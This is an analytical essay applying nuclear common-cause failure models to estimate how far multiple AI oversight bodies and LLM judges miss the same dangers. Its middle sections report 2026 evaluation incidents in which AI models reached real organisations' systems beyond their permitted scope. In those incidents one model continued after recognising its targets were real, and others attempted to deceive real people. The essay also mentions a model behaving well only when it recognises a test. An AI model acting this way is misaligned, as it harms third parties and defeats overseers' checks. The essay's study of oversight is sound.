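| Lessons from safety training carry over dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Dung and Mai mark 27 of the 49 pairings of technique and condition as vulnerable and three as unclear. The three feedback techniques share five vulnerabilities, which Dung and Mai attribute largely to the training process they all rely on. This is a design coupling in nuclear safety terminology. Debate and representation engineering are a better combination because only the last condition clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they note that whether debate works in practice is an open question.

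The marks show where techniques might fail together, but not how likely this is. Some marks are also doubtful. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification in their table as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. A second coder, as used for the nuclear database, would probably have caught this. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and expect evidence to revise it.

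Dung and Mai leave governance controls, monitoring and safety evaluations out of their comparison, but regard them as promising additional layers because these differ so much from training techniques. That may be right, but even if testing differs from training, two testers may not differ from each other.

### The Irregular incidents

In a 2026 case, several checkers overlooked the same thing. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, ran exercises in which AI models had to break into fictional companies and retrieve hidden information. In a few runs between spring and summer, the models reached real organisations over the internet.

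Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six runs. Four of those runs affected the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-Party Cyber Evaluations Involving OpenAI Models* that its models also broke into a real website during Irregular's tests. Models from Meta and Google reportedly reached real systems as well. Irregular, the contractor, confirms in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that several customers were involved but does not name them.

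Anthropic and OpenAI both report that the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but the connection was open. One of the fictional companies also had a name that matched a real domain. Irregular had a procedure for checking such names, but its initial review missed the little-known site. When models failed to reach the fictional company inside the test, some targeted the real one.

The discovery began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started to review its own tests two days later. It checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

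#### What failed together

Two safety functions failed. The test environments did not contain the models, and the organisations running the tests did not notice.

The containment failure affected several developers at once because they relied on barriers from one supplier rather than building their own. Under the nuclear rules, it is better to treat this as a failure of shared equipment than as a common-cause failure, which it resembles. An analyst should name that supplier in the fault tree.

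The accounts differ on how much the containment failures had in common. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to the same underlying issue in a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Both could be partly right if all three incidents shared the open connection but only one involved the matching name. The cause is also in some doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI call the open connection a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. But an unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that the environment had internet access for realism and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The first version suggests an installation error, which belongs in the design group, while the second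 suggests an inadequate procedure, which belongs in the human group.

The failure to notice fits the definition of a common-cause failure better. Anthropic had transcripts of the runs and Irregular had logs, so either could have raised the alarm without the other, but for about three months neither did. The table codes this failure for Anthropic's tests, using illustrative judgements that neither company has made or endorsed.

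| Item on the form | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause group | Anthropic and Irregular, as monitors of the same tests | Each had records that could reveal the problem |
| Cause | Human: inadequate procedure | Checks before and during the tests did not reveal the open connection |
| Coupling factor | Operation: same operating procedure | Both relied on a set-up that neither had fully verified |
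| Timing | 1.0 | There is no record of either noticing a breach between April and 23 July |
| Shared cause | 0.5 | The same omission probably explains both failures, but the accounts leave room for separate causes |
| Impairment | 1.0 for each | Neither noticed in time to stop the models from entering real systems |
| Shock type | Non-lethal | "Lethal" is for a cause that is certain to defeat the whole group |
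| Discovery | Review prompted by another developer's incident | Routine monitoring did not find the problem |

The shared-cause score is the hardest to decide. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped, which supports a high score. If both assumed that the tests were isolated, neither had much reason to search the records for real targets.

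But the incidents were also very hard to find, and two monitors can easily miss a rare event without any shared cause. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If, for example, two reviewers had each independently read 1,000 runs chosen at random, each would have had about a 4% chance of opening any of the six, and about 92% of the time neither would have opened one. Automated monitoring was also difficult. Irregular explains that the tests consist of simulated attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what the models are supposed to do, and that the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. A score of 0.5 reflects both the possibility of a shared cause and the possibility that the monitors missed the incidents independently.

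A separate record would cover OpenAI's tests, with OpenAI and Irregular as the group. The nuclear manual similarly uses one record per reactor when diesel generators at two reactors on one site have the same defect. An analyst could not score the timing because OpenAI does not date its models' runs. Both groups should exclude the organisations whose systems the models entered. At least two of the three in Anthropic's case had not noticed either, but their job was to protect their own systems, not to oversee the tests.

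The models could have provided another layer of protection by recognising that their targets were real and stopping, but only one of Anthropic's three did. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying the systems as real in its written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The false statement about internet access probably contributed, and if so, the same mistaken premise weakened both the human checks and the models' restraint. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences between the models because this was not a controlled comparison.

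These incidents show that two organisations with access to evidence of the same problem can both overlook it for months. They do not show that anyone misjudged how dangerous a model was, which is the kind of miss in the running example. They also show that a series of disclosures may involve little independent discovery. Notice passed from Anthropic to Irregular to OpenAI, starting with a review that Anthropic might not have begun without the Hugging Face incident. When a nuclear plant operator finds that one safety component has failed, it is generally required to test similar ones. Anthropic's review served the same purpose but was voluntary.

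### The UK AI Security Institute's incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had incidents of its own in July, during tests of models from the same two developers. The outcomes resembled those of the Irregular incidents, but the causes differed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Irregular's environment had internet access because of a misconfiguration, while UK AISI had granted access deliberately.

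UK AISI wanted the models to work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks that the models could attack and put several other systems off limits, but did not specify which uses of the open internet were allowed. UK AISI regards this gap as a possible contributing cause of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted. Axios attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to deceive real people and compromise real projects.

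UK AISI's researchers trace the nineteen actions to a few connected behaviours. Under the nuclear manual's rule for such cases, analysts count each part only once per event, because counting repeated failures would make the event look more severe. On that basis, UK AISI had one failure of containment rather than nineteen failures of oversight, and the incomplete instructions were a likely cause.

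UK AISI had no comparable detection failure. The tests began on 25 July. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is not fast when a model is acting on the live internet, but it is much faster than three months. UK AISI may have noticed sooner because it knew the connection was open, or the data transfers may have been easier to spot.

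Irregular's and UK AISI's containment failures may have had a common cause. Both organisations ran models with their usual safeguards switched off, and neither had technical controls that kept the models away from real targets. Irregular links many recent incidents at different organisations to internet access during testing, and calls for common standards. On the nuclear scale, the shared-cause score would be about 0.1, since the immediate causes were different and the deeper one is speculative. Coding the two as a single event at full strength would overstate how closely the failures are linked and distort any later estimate.

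### Remedies for the cause and for the coupling

The nuclear manual distinguishes defences against a cause, which make each part fail less often, from defences against a coupling factor, which make parts less likely to fail together. Most of the remedies for these incidents are defences against a cause. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor, and plans to check the names of imaginary companies repeatedly, because new domains appear all the time. UK AISI is building network controls and real-time monitoring that should block a model before it can interact with outside systems.

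Irregular also plans a clearer process for agreeing and documenting each test's set-up with its customers. This would make another misunderstanding less likely, but it could make the contractor and the developer more likely to fail together, because both would rely on the same document. If that document were wrong about the internet connection, a developer could catch the error by trying the connection itself before each test.

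## Estimating what each added body contributes

The checklist of coupling factors identifies bodies that might miss a danger together, but not how often they would. Nuclear engineers estimate this frequency with ratio models, and an analyst can use the same models to calculate what a second, third or fourth oversight body would add.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest ratio model uses only Fleming's beta factor, β. If a body has a miss rate of q, the part it shares with the whole group is β × q and the individual part is (1 − β) × q. All m bodies miss a danger if the shared cause is at work, or if each of them misses it for reasons of its own. The individual misses are independent of one another, so

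joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ᵐ

The formula is approximate because it ignores the small overlap between the two routes.

In the running example, q is 0.2. If β is 0.3, also an invented figure, the shared part of q is 0.06 and the individual part is 0.14. For simplicity, β here covers every shared cause, including the unrepresentative evidence that had its own event in the fault tree.

| Bodies | Calculation | Joint miss rate | Dangers that only the last body catches, per 10,000 |
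|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 + 0.14 | 0.200 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 + 0.14² | 0.080 | 1,204 |
| 3 | 0.06 + 0.14³ | 0.063 | 169 |
| 4 | 0.06 + 0.14⁴ | 0.060 | 24 |

The second body reduces the joint miss rate by 60%, but the fourth reduces it by less than 4%. The tester misses 40% of the dangers that the developer's team missed, the institute misses 79% of those that both missed, and the regulator misses 96% of those that all three missed. These conditional miss rates rise because, once several bodies have missed a danger, the most likely explanation is a shared cause, which will make the next body miss it too.

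The joint miss rate cannot fall below βq, however many bodies are added. Even a hundred similar bodies would still miss 600 dangers in every 10,000. Two bodies with a β of 0.1 would have a joint miss rate of 0.052, which is lower than any number of bodies can reach with a β of 0.3.

More careful work by each body may not lower the floor either. Suppose all four bodies halve their independent misses. Each body's miss rate falls from 0.2 to 0.13, but the shared part stays at 0.06, so the joint miss rate hardly changes and β rises from 0.3 to 0.46. A high β can therefore mean that bodies share many misses or that they make few independent ones.

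### Causes that defeat only some of the bodies

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every member of the group. That is true by definition for a pair, but often false for a larger group. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) identified 20 versions of the model. It reports that the original works well at low levels of redundancy, such as two parts of which only one must work, but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in larger groups. The model is likely to have the same problem when applied to oversight bodies. For example, a faulty benchmark used by the tester and the institute would not mislead a regulator that never looked at it.

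The Multiple Greek Letter model repairs this by adding parameters. For a group of four there are three:

- β is the fraction of a body's misses whose cause also defeats at least one other body.
- γ is the fraction of those shared misses whose cause defeats at least two others.
- δ is the fraction of the misses counted under γ whose cause defeats all three others.

A single cause defeats all four bodies with probability βγδq. If γ and δ are both 1, the result is the beta-factor model again.

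Estimating the additional parameters requires additional data on how many bodies failed because of each cause. Suppose that the four bodies all check for the same 1,000 dangers, that each misses 200, and that an analyst can trace every miss to its cause. An event here is one cause leading one or more bodies to miss one danger.

| Bodies defeated by the cause | Events | Misses, counted body by body | Share of events |
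|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 560 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 15 | 60 | 0.023 |

Of the 800 misses, 240 have a shared cause, so β is 0.3, as before. Half of those 240 (120 misses) involve at least three bodies, so γ is 0.5. Half of those 120 involve all four, so δ is also 0.5. A single cause makes all four bodies miss with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015. Including combinations, such as one cause making three bodies miss while the fourth misses independently, raises the joint miss rate to about 0.020.

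That is a third of the 0.060 from the beta-factor model, with the same β. The added bodies also look more valuable. The joint miss rate is now 0.200 with one body, 0.062 with two, 0.030 with three and 0.020 with four, so the fourth body removes about a third of the misses left by the first three. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a fourth body needs to know how many bodies each shared cause affects, as well as how common shared causes are.

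### The alpha-factor model

The last column of the table contains the alpha factors. Each one is the fraction of failure events in a group that involve exactly k of its parts:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of events in which one cause defeated exactly k of the m parts. The NRC uses this model in its own plant risk models, partly because analysts can calculate the factors directly from event counts.

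An alpha factor is a share of events, so an analyst still needs q to turn it into a probability. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, set out the conversion. When all the parts face each test together, as the four bodies do here, the probability that one cause defeats all m of them is

m × αₘ × q / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ)

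With the numbers above, this is 4 × 0.023 × 0.2 / 1.22, or 0.015 again. The Greek-letter and alpha models are two ways of describing the same record. The alpha model doesn't require a count of the dangers that were present, which is convenient when nobody knows that count, but estimating q does require it.

Oversight bodies with high miss rates can often miss the same danger by coincidence, which is rarely a problem with pumps. If a pump fails once in 1,000 starts, two independent pumps will fail together by coincidence in about one failure event in 2,000, so an analyst can treat nearly every double failure as having a shared cause. With four independent oversight bodies that each have a miss rate of 0.2, at least one would miss 59% of dangers, and about 31% of those would get past two or more. An analyst who treated every joint miss as a common-cause event would calculate an α₂ of 0.26,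 even though the bodies share no causes of failure. Analysts therefore have to investigate the cause of each joint miss before counting it as a common-cause event.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advised in 1992 that for groups of about five or more parts, there may be no recorded events of the most serious kind, so the values have to be based on engineering judgement. It saw little point in using a complicated model in such cases and recommended a detailed study of how people built and ran the system.

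### Bodies that are not alike

All of these models also assume that the members of a group are equally reliable. Oversight bodies are not, and using a single β for them can give impossible answers. Suppose one body misses 10% of dangers and another misses 40%. Applying a β of 0.3 to the second body implies that both bodies miss the same 12% of dangers, which is impossible because the first misses only 10%.

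The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* deals with this by limiting which parts can be grouped together. Parts so different that analysts use different failure data for them should generally not be in the same group. For example, a plant's ordinary emergency generators form one group, which usually excludes a backup generator of a different kind.

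The NRC acknowledges that this can understate the risk, since different types of machines may still share maintenance or an environment. In 1998, for example, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at one plant. The same compromise would be harder to defend for oversight bodies. A regulator that reads reports and a tester that runs experiments have very different miss rates, so the rule would separate them. The model would then treat them as independent even if the regulator was reading the tester's report. An analyst who separates them should include that dependence in the fault tree.

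Placing a body in several overlapping groups creates the opposite error. The risk model for one plant placed its five diesel generators in seven overlapping groups, some of which counted the same failures more than once. The NRC recommended a single group. An analyst could easily repeat the mistake by creating one group for bodies with the same benchmarks, another for bodies with the same assessors and a third for all of them.

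### Alpha factors for each cause

An ordinary alpha factor combines all causes, which is a drawback when an analyst already knows why one part failed and wants to know whether the same cause has affected the others. O'Connor and Mosleh adapted the model to account for causes in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, and the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory later developed a version called the causal alpha-factor model. To calculate αₖ for one cause, the analyst divides the number of events in which that cause defeated exactly k parts by the number of all failure events from that cause. The ordinary αₖ is the average of these causal factors, weighted by each cause's share of failure events.

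Ma and colleagues (2026) give values for one category of equipment, motor-driven pumps that fail to start. For a pair of these pumps, α₂ is the share of failure events that disable both.

| Cause | α₂ | Failure events that disable both pumps |
|---|---|---|
| All causes together | 0.0107 | 1 in 93 |
| Design | 0.0152 | 1 in 66 |
| Human | 0.0194 | 1 in 52 |
| Environment | 0.0347 | 1 in 29 |

The factors for the other two cause groups, component and "other", are lower than the overall value. The high factor for human causes is surprising, because these causes produce multiple failures slightly less often than average across all equipment, but almost twice as often for these pumps. A general ranking of causes can be wrong for a particular kind of equipment, and may also be wrong for a particular kind of oversight.

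The model would suit a common situation in AI testing, where one tester discovers that it missed a danger because of a faulty benchmark and others want to know whether they missed it too. The overall alpha factor would include slips by individual assessors, which have no bearing on that question.

Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, doubt that the nuclear data can support this much detail. They work for the power industry's research institute and for Westinghouse, and the industry had complained that the ordinary model counted irrelevant causes. They object mostly to the records. The database allows only one cause per event, although failures often have several. Coders have also recorded the same event inconsistently. One event appears as an installation error in one record and as an inadequate procedure in another.

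In the database, only two common-cause events have an unknown cause, compared with about 438 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues suspect that analysts investigate multiple failures more thoroughly than single ones. Oversight records could easily have the same bias, since a danger that several bodies missed would attract an inquiry, while one tester's mistake might get only a brief log entry.

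Dividing the data by cause also leaves little data in each category. About a quarter of the entries in the causal dataset have an error factor above 20, so the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. Wishart and colleagues would treat such entries as undetermined. Ma and colleagues also prefer, for now, to distinguish factors by type of equipment rather than by cause.

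The partial alpha-factor model, a related model that Ma and colleagues preferred in their 2021 study, may be more useful for comparing candidates for a new oversight body. It has a separate factor for each coupling factor and counts only those that the group shares. Suppose that half of all misses could spread between two testers through the developer's evidence, and that 40% of those do. Another fifth could spread through shared benchmarks, and 25% of those do. Then α₂ is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the pair's joint miss rate is about 0.094. If the second tester used its own benchmarks, α₂ would fall to 0.20 and the joint miss rate to about 0.084. These numbers are invented too, but the calculation shows how an analyst could compare the value of possible second testers with identical miss rates.

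### Why the nuclear values cannot be carried over

The pump value of 0.0107 is a poor starting point for oversight bodies because it describes machines that start or fail to start, not organisations that might rely on the same developer, benchmarks or ideas. For two bodies that each have a miss rate of 0.2, it would give a joint miss rate of 0.043, barely above the 0.040 for complete independence.

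Alpha factors do not transfer well even within a power plant. Ma and colleagues report that the starting estimates for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the general figure, while those for strainers are two to three times that figure or more. The NRC is also wary of applying one reactor's generator factors to a group that includes the neighboring reactor's generators, because this may overstate how closely the machines are linked. If the factors may not hold for similar generators on the same site, there is no good reason to expect them to hold for a government institute.

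The same caution applies to rules of thumb. The IAEA suggested that common-cause failures typically account for at most a fifth of a single part's failure probability, and that an analyst could use this fraction as a reasonable worst case. The invented β of 0.3 exceeds that limit, and nobody has established one for oversight bodies.

Even nuclear data are becoming scarce. The US database recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, two of them complete failures. Ma and colleagues warn that this decline will make the factors harder to estimate.

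### Turning a checklist into a beta

Engineers without failure records often estimate β from a checklist. An expert scores a system's defences against shared failure, and a formula or table converts the scores into a β. According to Govardhan Rao and colleagues, there are several such methods:

| Method | Factors scored |
|---|---|
| Partial beta factor (1987) | 19 |
| Humphreys' method (1987) | 8 |
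| Unified Partial Method (1996) | 8 |
| Methods that follow IEC 61508 (2004 onwards) | 13 |

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems. To estimate β, the analyst gives points for measures such as separating the channels, using different technologies and training staff, then looks up the total in a table. A higher score means a lower β. The standard has a second β for dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect, since a warning about one channel may allow repairs before the next one fails. In a rough parallel for oversight, if one tester announces a flaw in a benchmark while others are still working, the others have time to replace it.

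The partial-beta method, which came from Britain, uses multiplication. The expert gives each defence a partial β, and the product of these is the β for the system. An invented version for oversight bodies might look like this:

| Defence | Partial β if present | Partial β if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Different grading models | 0.7 | 1 |
| Different benchmarks | 0.6 | 1 |
| Evidence gathered directly, without relying on the developer's documents | 0.8 | 1 |
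| No assessors in common | 0.9 | 1 |

Bodies with all four defences would have a β of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.30. If they shared benchmarks, β would be about 0.50, and the joint miss rate of four bodies would rise from 0.060 to 0.101.

The multiplication is questionable because it gives full credit for every defence, even when one follows from another. A tester may choose a different grading model only because it wrote its own benchmark, and the table would then count one decision twice. A β of 1 for bodies with no defences is also an assumption, since two teams with the same tools could still notice different things.

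#### Could anyone calibrate such a table?

To calibrate the table, an analyst would have to compare its predictions with the share of misses that groups of bodies have in common. If the true β for one pair is 0.3, the analyst would need to know the causes of about 84 misses by one of the bodies to estimate β to within about 0.1, 95% of the time. With a miss rate of 0.2, that body would have to check for about 420 known dangers to produce that many misses.

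A table with eight factors would need at least eight such groups, each with a different combination of defences, which means about 3,360 checks for dangers known to be present. The public record contains far fewer. The Irregular incidents amount to one or two coded events, and they are not the kind the table would have to predict.

Engineers have adapted scoring methods to new fields before. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe a 2015 method for space launch vehicles, which tailored an existing one to eight factors that contribute to shared failures in those vehicles. Scoring the factors still took expert judgement. Specialists in AI testing could write a similar scoring table now, and it might help them rank two proposed testers by how much each has in common with the existing bodies. But until somebody calibrates the table, any β calculated from it would be an opinion, even if it were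 given to two decimal places.

Calibration would also leave all these methods with a single β for all dangers, although some dangers are hard for everyone to find.

### Whether the other bodies keep working as hard

All the calculations so far assume that adding a body doesn't change how hard the others work. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure, because each may work less hard, believing the others will stop an intruder. He adds that redundancy can create new common-cause failures and tempt people to take greater risks.

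The beta-factor model can show how much loss of effort would cancel the benefit of adding another body. With β still at 0.3 and each body initially missing 20% of dangers, a second body adds nothing if its arrival raises both miss rates to about 40%. A third adds nothing if all three then miss 25%, and a fourth adds nothing if all four then miss about 20.8%.

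## Why separate reviewers miss the same cases

Two oversight bodies that share no tests, staff, funds or evidence may still tend to miss the same dangers, because some dangers are hard for anyone to find. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might get past every tester that judges models by their behaviour. The checklist of coupling factors would show no connection between those testers. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this effect in the 1980s, while considering whether critical systems should run several versions of the same program.

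### How difficulty links separate bodies

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why these programs generally would not fail independently, even though engineers had hoped they would.

Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program, and considered what share of them would get each input wrong. For oversight, let θ(x) be the share of possible bodies that would miss danger x. If an analyst picks two bodies at random, and neither influences the other, both miss that danger with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all dangers. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

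joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint miss rate under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty across dangers. Because variance is never negative, a typical pair of reviewers has a joint miss rate at least as high as it would be under independence, and the two rates are equal only if every danger is equally hard to catch.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens because tails on the first coin is a sign that the condition probably favours tails, even though the coins don't affect each other. In the same way, one body's miss is a sign that the danger is probably hard to spot.

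Suppose that one danger in eight is hard, and that every body misses 90% of the hard dangers and 10% of the rest. These numbers are invented, like the others in the running example. The average miss rate is still 0.2, but its variance across dangers is 0.07, so two bodies both miss a danger with probability 0.2² + 0.07 = 0.11.

| Bodies | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with hard dangers | Share of the earlier bodies' joint misses that the last body also misses |
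|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.200 | – |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.110 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.092 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.082 | 89% |

With four bodies, the joint miss rate is about 51 times what it would be if they missed dangers independently, and nearly all the joint misses are hard dangers. Each new body still catches one hard danger in ten, so adding bodies keeps lowering the rate, but it would take 42 to get it below 0.0016. An analyst who fitted a beta factor to the first two bodies would get 0.5 and might look for a shared cause that does not exist.

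Variation in difficulty can increase the number of reviewers needed even when most of them would catch the hardest cases. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a tenth of the programs fail on the hardest inputs, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but takes 17 with this variation in difficulty.

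Their systems also differ from oversight because they depend on a majority vote. If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. An extra oversight body cannot raise the joint miss rate this way, because only one body has to detect a danger. But if a danger counted as found only when most bodies reported it, three bodies in the example would miss 0.146 of dangers, and no number of bodies could get below 0.125.

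### Bodies with different strengths

The result describes an average pair from one population, in which the same dangers are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller generalised it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the same relationship for an AI system that produces code and another that checks it. For bodies A and B,

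joint miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if dangers that are hard for reviewer A also tend to be hard for reviewer B. If those dangers tend to be easier for B, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer dangers than it would if A and B failed independently.

Suppose the first body is the one from the table, while the second misses only 0.1 of the hard dangers but 0.214 of the rest. The second body's overall miss rate is 0.2 as well. Together they miss

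0.125 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.875 × 0.1 × 0.214 = 0.03

which is less than the 0.04 of independence. A second body like the first, with the same overall miss rate, would have given 0.11.

The pair in this example can do better than independence only if the second body misses a smaller share of the dangers that are hard for the first body than of the rest, which is a demanding condition. If the second body missed half of the hard ones and 0.157 of the others, its miss rate would again be 0.2, but the pair would miss 0.07 of all dangers. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, accordingly describes doing better than independence as a theoretical possibility.

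Engineers distinguish two ways that teams can end up with different methods. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee's model represents natural diversity, where teams work separately and choose their own methods, while Littlewood and Miller's model represents forced diversity, where a higher authority requires the teams to use different methods. Oversight bodies that choose their own tests have only natural diversity, which does not ensure that they will find different cases hard.

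### Programs that people and AI agents wrote separately

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million.

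Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. The students had also given similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, as the difficulty model would predict.

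In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If their failures were independent, about 115 would be expected.

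Using a different agent system reduced identical failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

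Ron and colleagues emphasise that voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average would be about 173. A majority vote easily overrules one bad program, but it did much less to correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

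The replication has only one specification and one program from each combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) is broader, covering 224 problems, twelve models and five languages. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than it would if their programs failed independently.

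Neither experiment with AI shows how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Models may make the same mistake because the problem is hard, or because they picked up the same habit from the text they were both trained on. A hard problem would affect almost any checker, but one that learned differently might not have the habit.

### Language models as judges

Oversight bodies face this problem more directly when they use language models to grade test results. Researchers call these models judges, and some have tried to improve on a single judge by having several vote.

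Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. To measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

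effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means no tendency to err together, and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

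Effective votes measure how informative a panel's average is, while the count of shared errors is closer to a joint miss rate. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. At their average error rate of about 0.325, two independent judges would both have been wrong on about 105 items, and three would all have been wrong on about 34. By this measure, too, the nine judges were equivalent to between two and three independent ones.

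Kohli tried to control for difficulty by grouping the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. This explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 14% with a finer grouping. However, the items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty could still explain some of the remaining gap. Some of the "errors" are also debatable, because where people disagree about a pair of sentences, nine models may have agreed on a reasonable minority answer.

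#### Whether a different provider helps

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the most capable AI judges tend to make the same errors even when they come from different companies, which gives an analyst little support for counting them as separate in the dependency matrix. The judges picked the better of two answers in 400 pairs from a public benchmark. The average correlation between the errors of frontier judges from different providers was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so as a panel they were worth 1.4 independent votes.

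Those three judges made only about 30 errors each, so the estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.68. On a second dataset, where they made many more errors, the correlation was 0.60.

The most independent combination mixed strong and weak judges. The correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The three-company panel was more accurate by majority vote, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel. But a body that investigates every warning doesn't need a majority, so it could gain from a weaker judge that misses different cases, if it can handle the extra false alarms.

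Older and larger comparisons suggest that the provider matters somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on another. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they were from different companies.

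Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. They also found that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Barring a model from grading its own answers therefore does not remove the bias if the replacement makes similar mistakes.

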